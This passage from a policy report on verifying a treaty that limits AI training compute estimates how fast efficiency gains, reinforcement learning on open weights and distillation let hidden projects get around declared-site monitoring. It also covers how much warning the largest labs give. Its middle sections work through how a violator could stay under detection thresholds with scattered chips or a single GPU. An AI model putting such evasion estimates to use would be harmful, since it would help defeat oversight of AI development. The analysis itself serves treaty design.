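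Multiplying k by seven would be a mistake, because loss falls both when a developer finds better methods and when it uses more compute, and the graph does not separate the two. OpenAI's slow years also make the later fall look steeper. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the fall would slow again once the backlog was used up.

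In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions another doubt, that the shape of the graph could be partly an artefact of the measurement, though he thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample of its own code. The useful number for a verifier would be the loss that a fixed amount of compute achieves each year, which OpenAI's graph does not show. Until developers publish that number, 1.9 and 3 are reasonable values to plan with, but a treaty that fails if k reaches 10 would be risky.

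### Starting from someone else's model

Pretraining loss also misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning.

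A violator doing hidden work can skip pretraining by starting from the weights of a good open model, which was already trained for months on someone else's chips. Adding 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would take about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days. Separate sites can generate the model's attempts with little communication, so reinforcement learning also suits scattered chips better than pretraining does.

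Negotiators would have to decide whether the original developer's operations count towards the new total. If they do, a hospital that adapts a very large open model to its own records may have to declare a frontier training run. If they don't, the hidden group can stay far below the threshold. Scher and colleagues avoid the choice by proposing a separate, much lower limit of 10^23 operations on training added to an existing model.

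A developer can also train on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek released small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the help of its large R1 model. The small models became much better at mathematics. If an example averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through all of them with a model of 32 billion weights took about

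6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 operations

which a single H100 could perform in about three weeks. No satellite or power meter will find that. The company whose model supplies the answers has a better chance, because it can see a customer asking hundreds of thousands of similar questions, but only if the model runs on its own servers. Distillation mostly helps followers catch up, since the student learns what the teacher can already do.

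### How much warning the largest sites give

Defenders of the small-numbers approach can reasonably reply that a dangerous ability will probably appear first in a model from one of the largest declared sites, where inspectors are already watching, and that the rest of the world will need time to reproduce it. Baker and colleagues roughly agree. They think nobody can permanently prevent a given level of capability from spreading, so verification should cover the newest models and give governments time to prepare defences.

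The formula for the falling requirement gives a rough estimate of that time. Suppose that the leader uses 10^27 operations and the largest site anyone could hide has 10,000 H100s. In 100 days the hidden site can perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, 29 times fewer. It has to wait until better methods close the gap, which takes

log 29 ÷ log k

years. That is about five years with k = 1.9, three years with k = 3 and a year and a half with k = 10. The estimate assumes that the hidden group learns every new method as soon as anyone discovers it, which makes the wait too short, and that it starts from nothing, which makes the wait too long.

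Followers have been much faster than this in practice. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1's training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold in the reference case. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were also about four months behind the leading models. These followers worked openly, often had large clusters, and could study the leader's product. Their speed shows that there would be little warning of a capable rival, but not how quickly a secret project with a few thousand chips could catch up.

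Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The second estimate is more encouraging for an agreement between the two countries, but it depends on both keeping their models' weights secret, because anyone who stole the weights would catch up immediately.

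Four to six months is enough time to repair many software flaws before more people can exploit them, but far too little to develop and distribute a new vaccine. How much of that time governments could use would depend on when they learned of the model. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, and its rivals and the public may not know about it until then. In the reference case, the other government would hear before training began, which could add several months. The notice would give the size of the run, but nobody would yet know what the model could do.

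The reply also assumes that size is what makes a system dangerous. The largest developers have usually been first so far, but o3 shows how much a new training method can add without a better base model. A small group that discovered the next such method could apply it to an open model and move ahead in one field, such as hacking, without running a large site. Inspectors would then have to rely on an employee talking or someone noticing the attacks.
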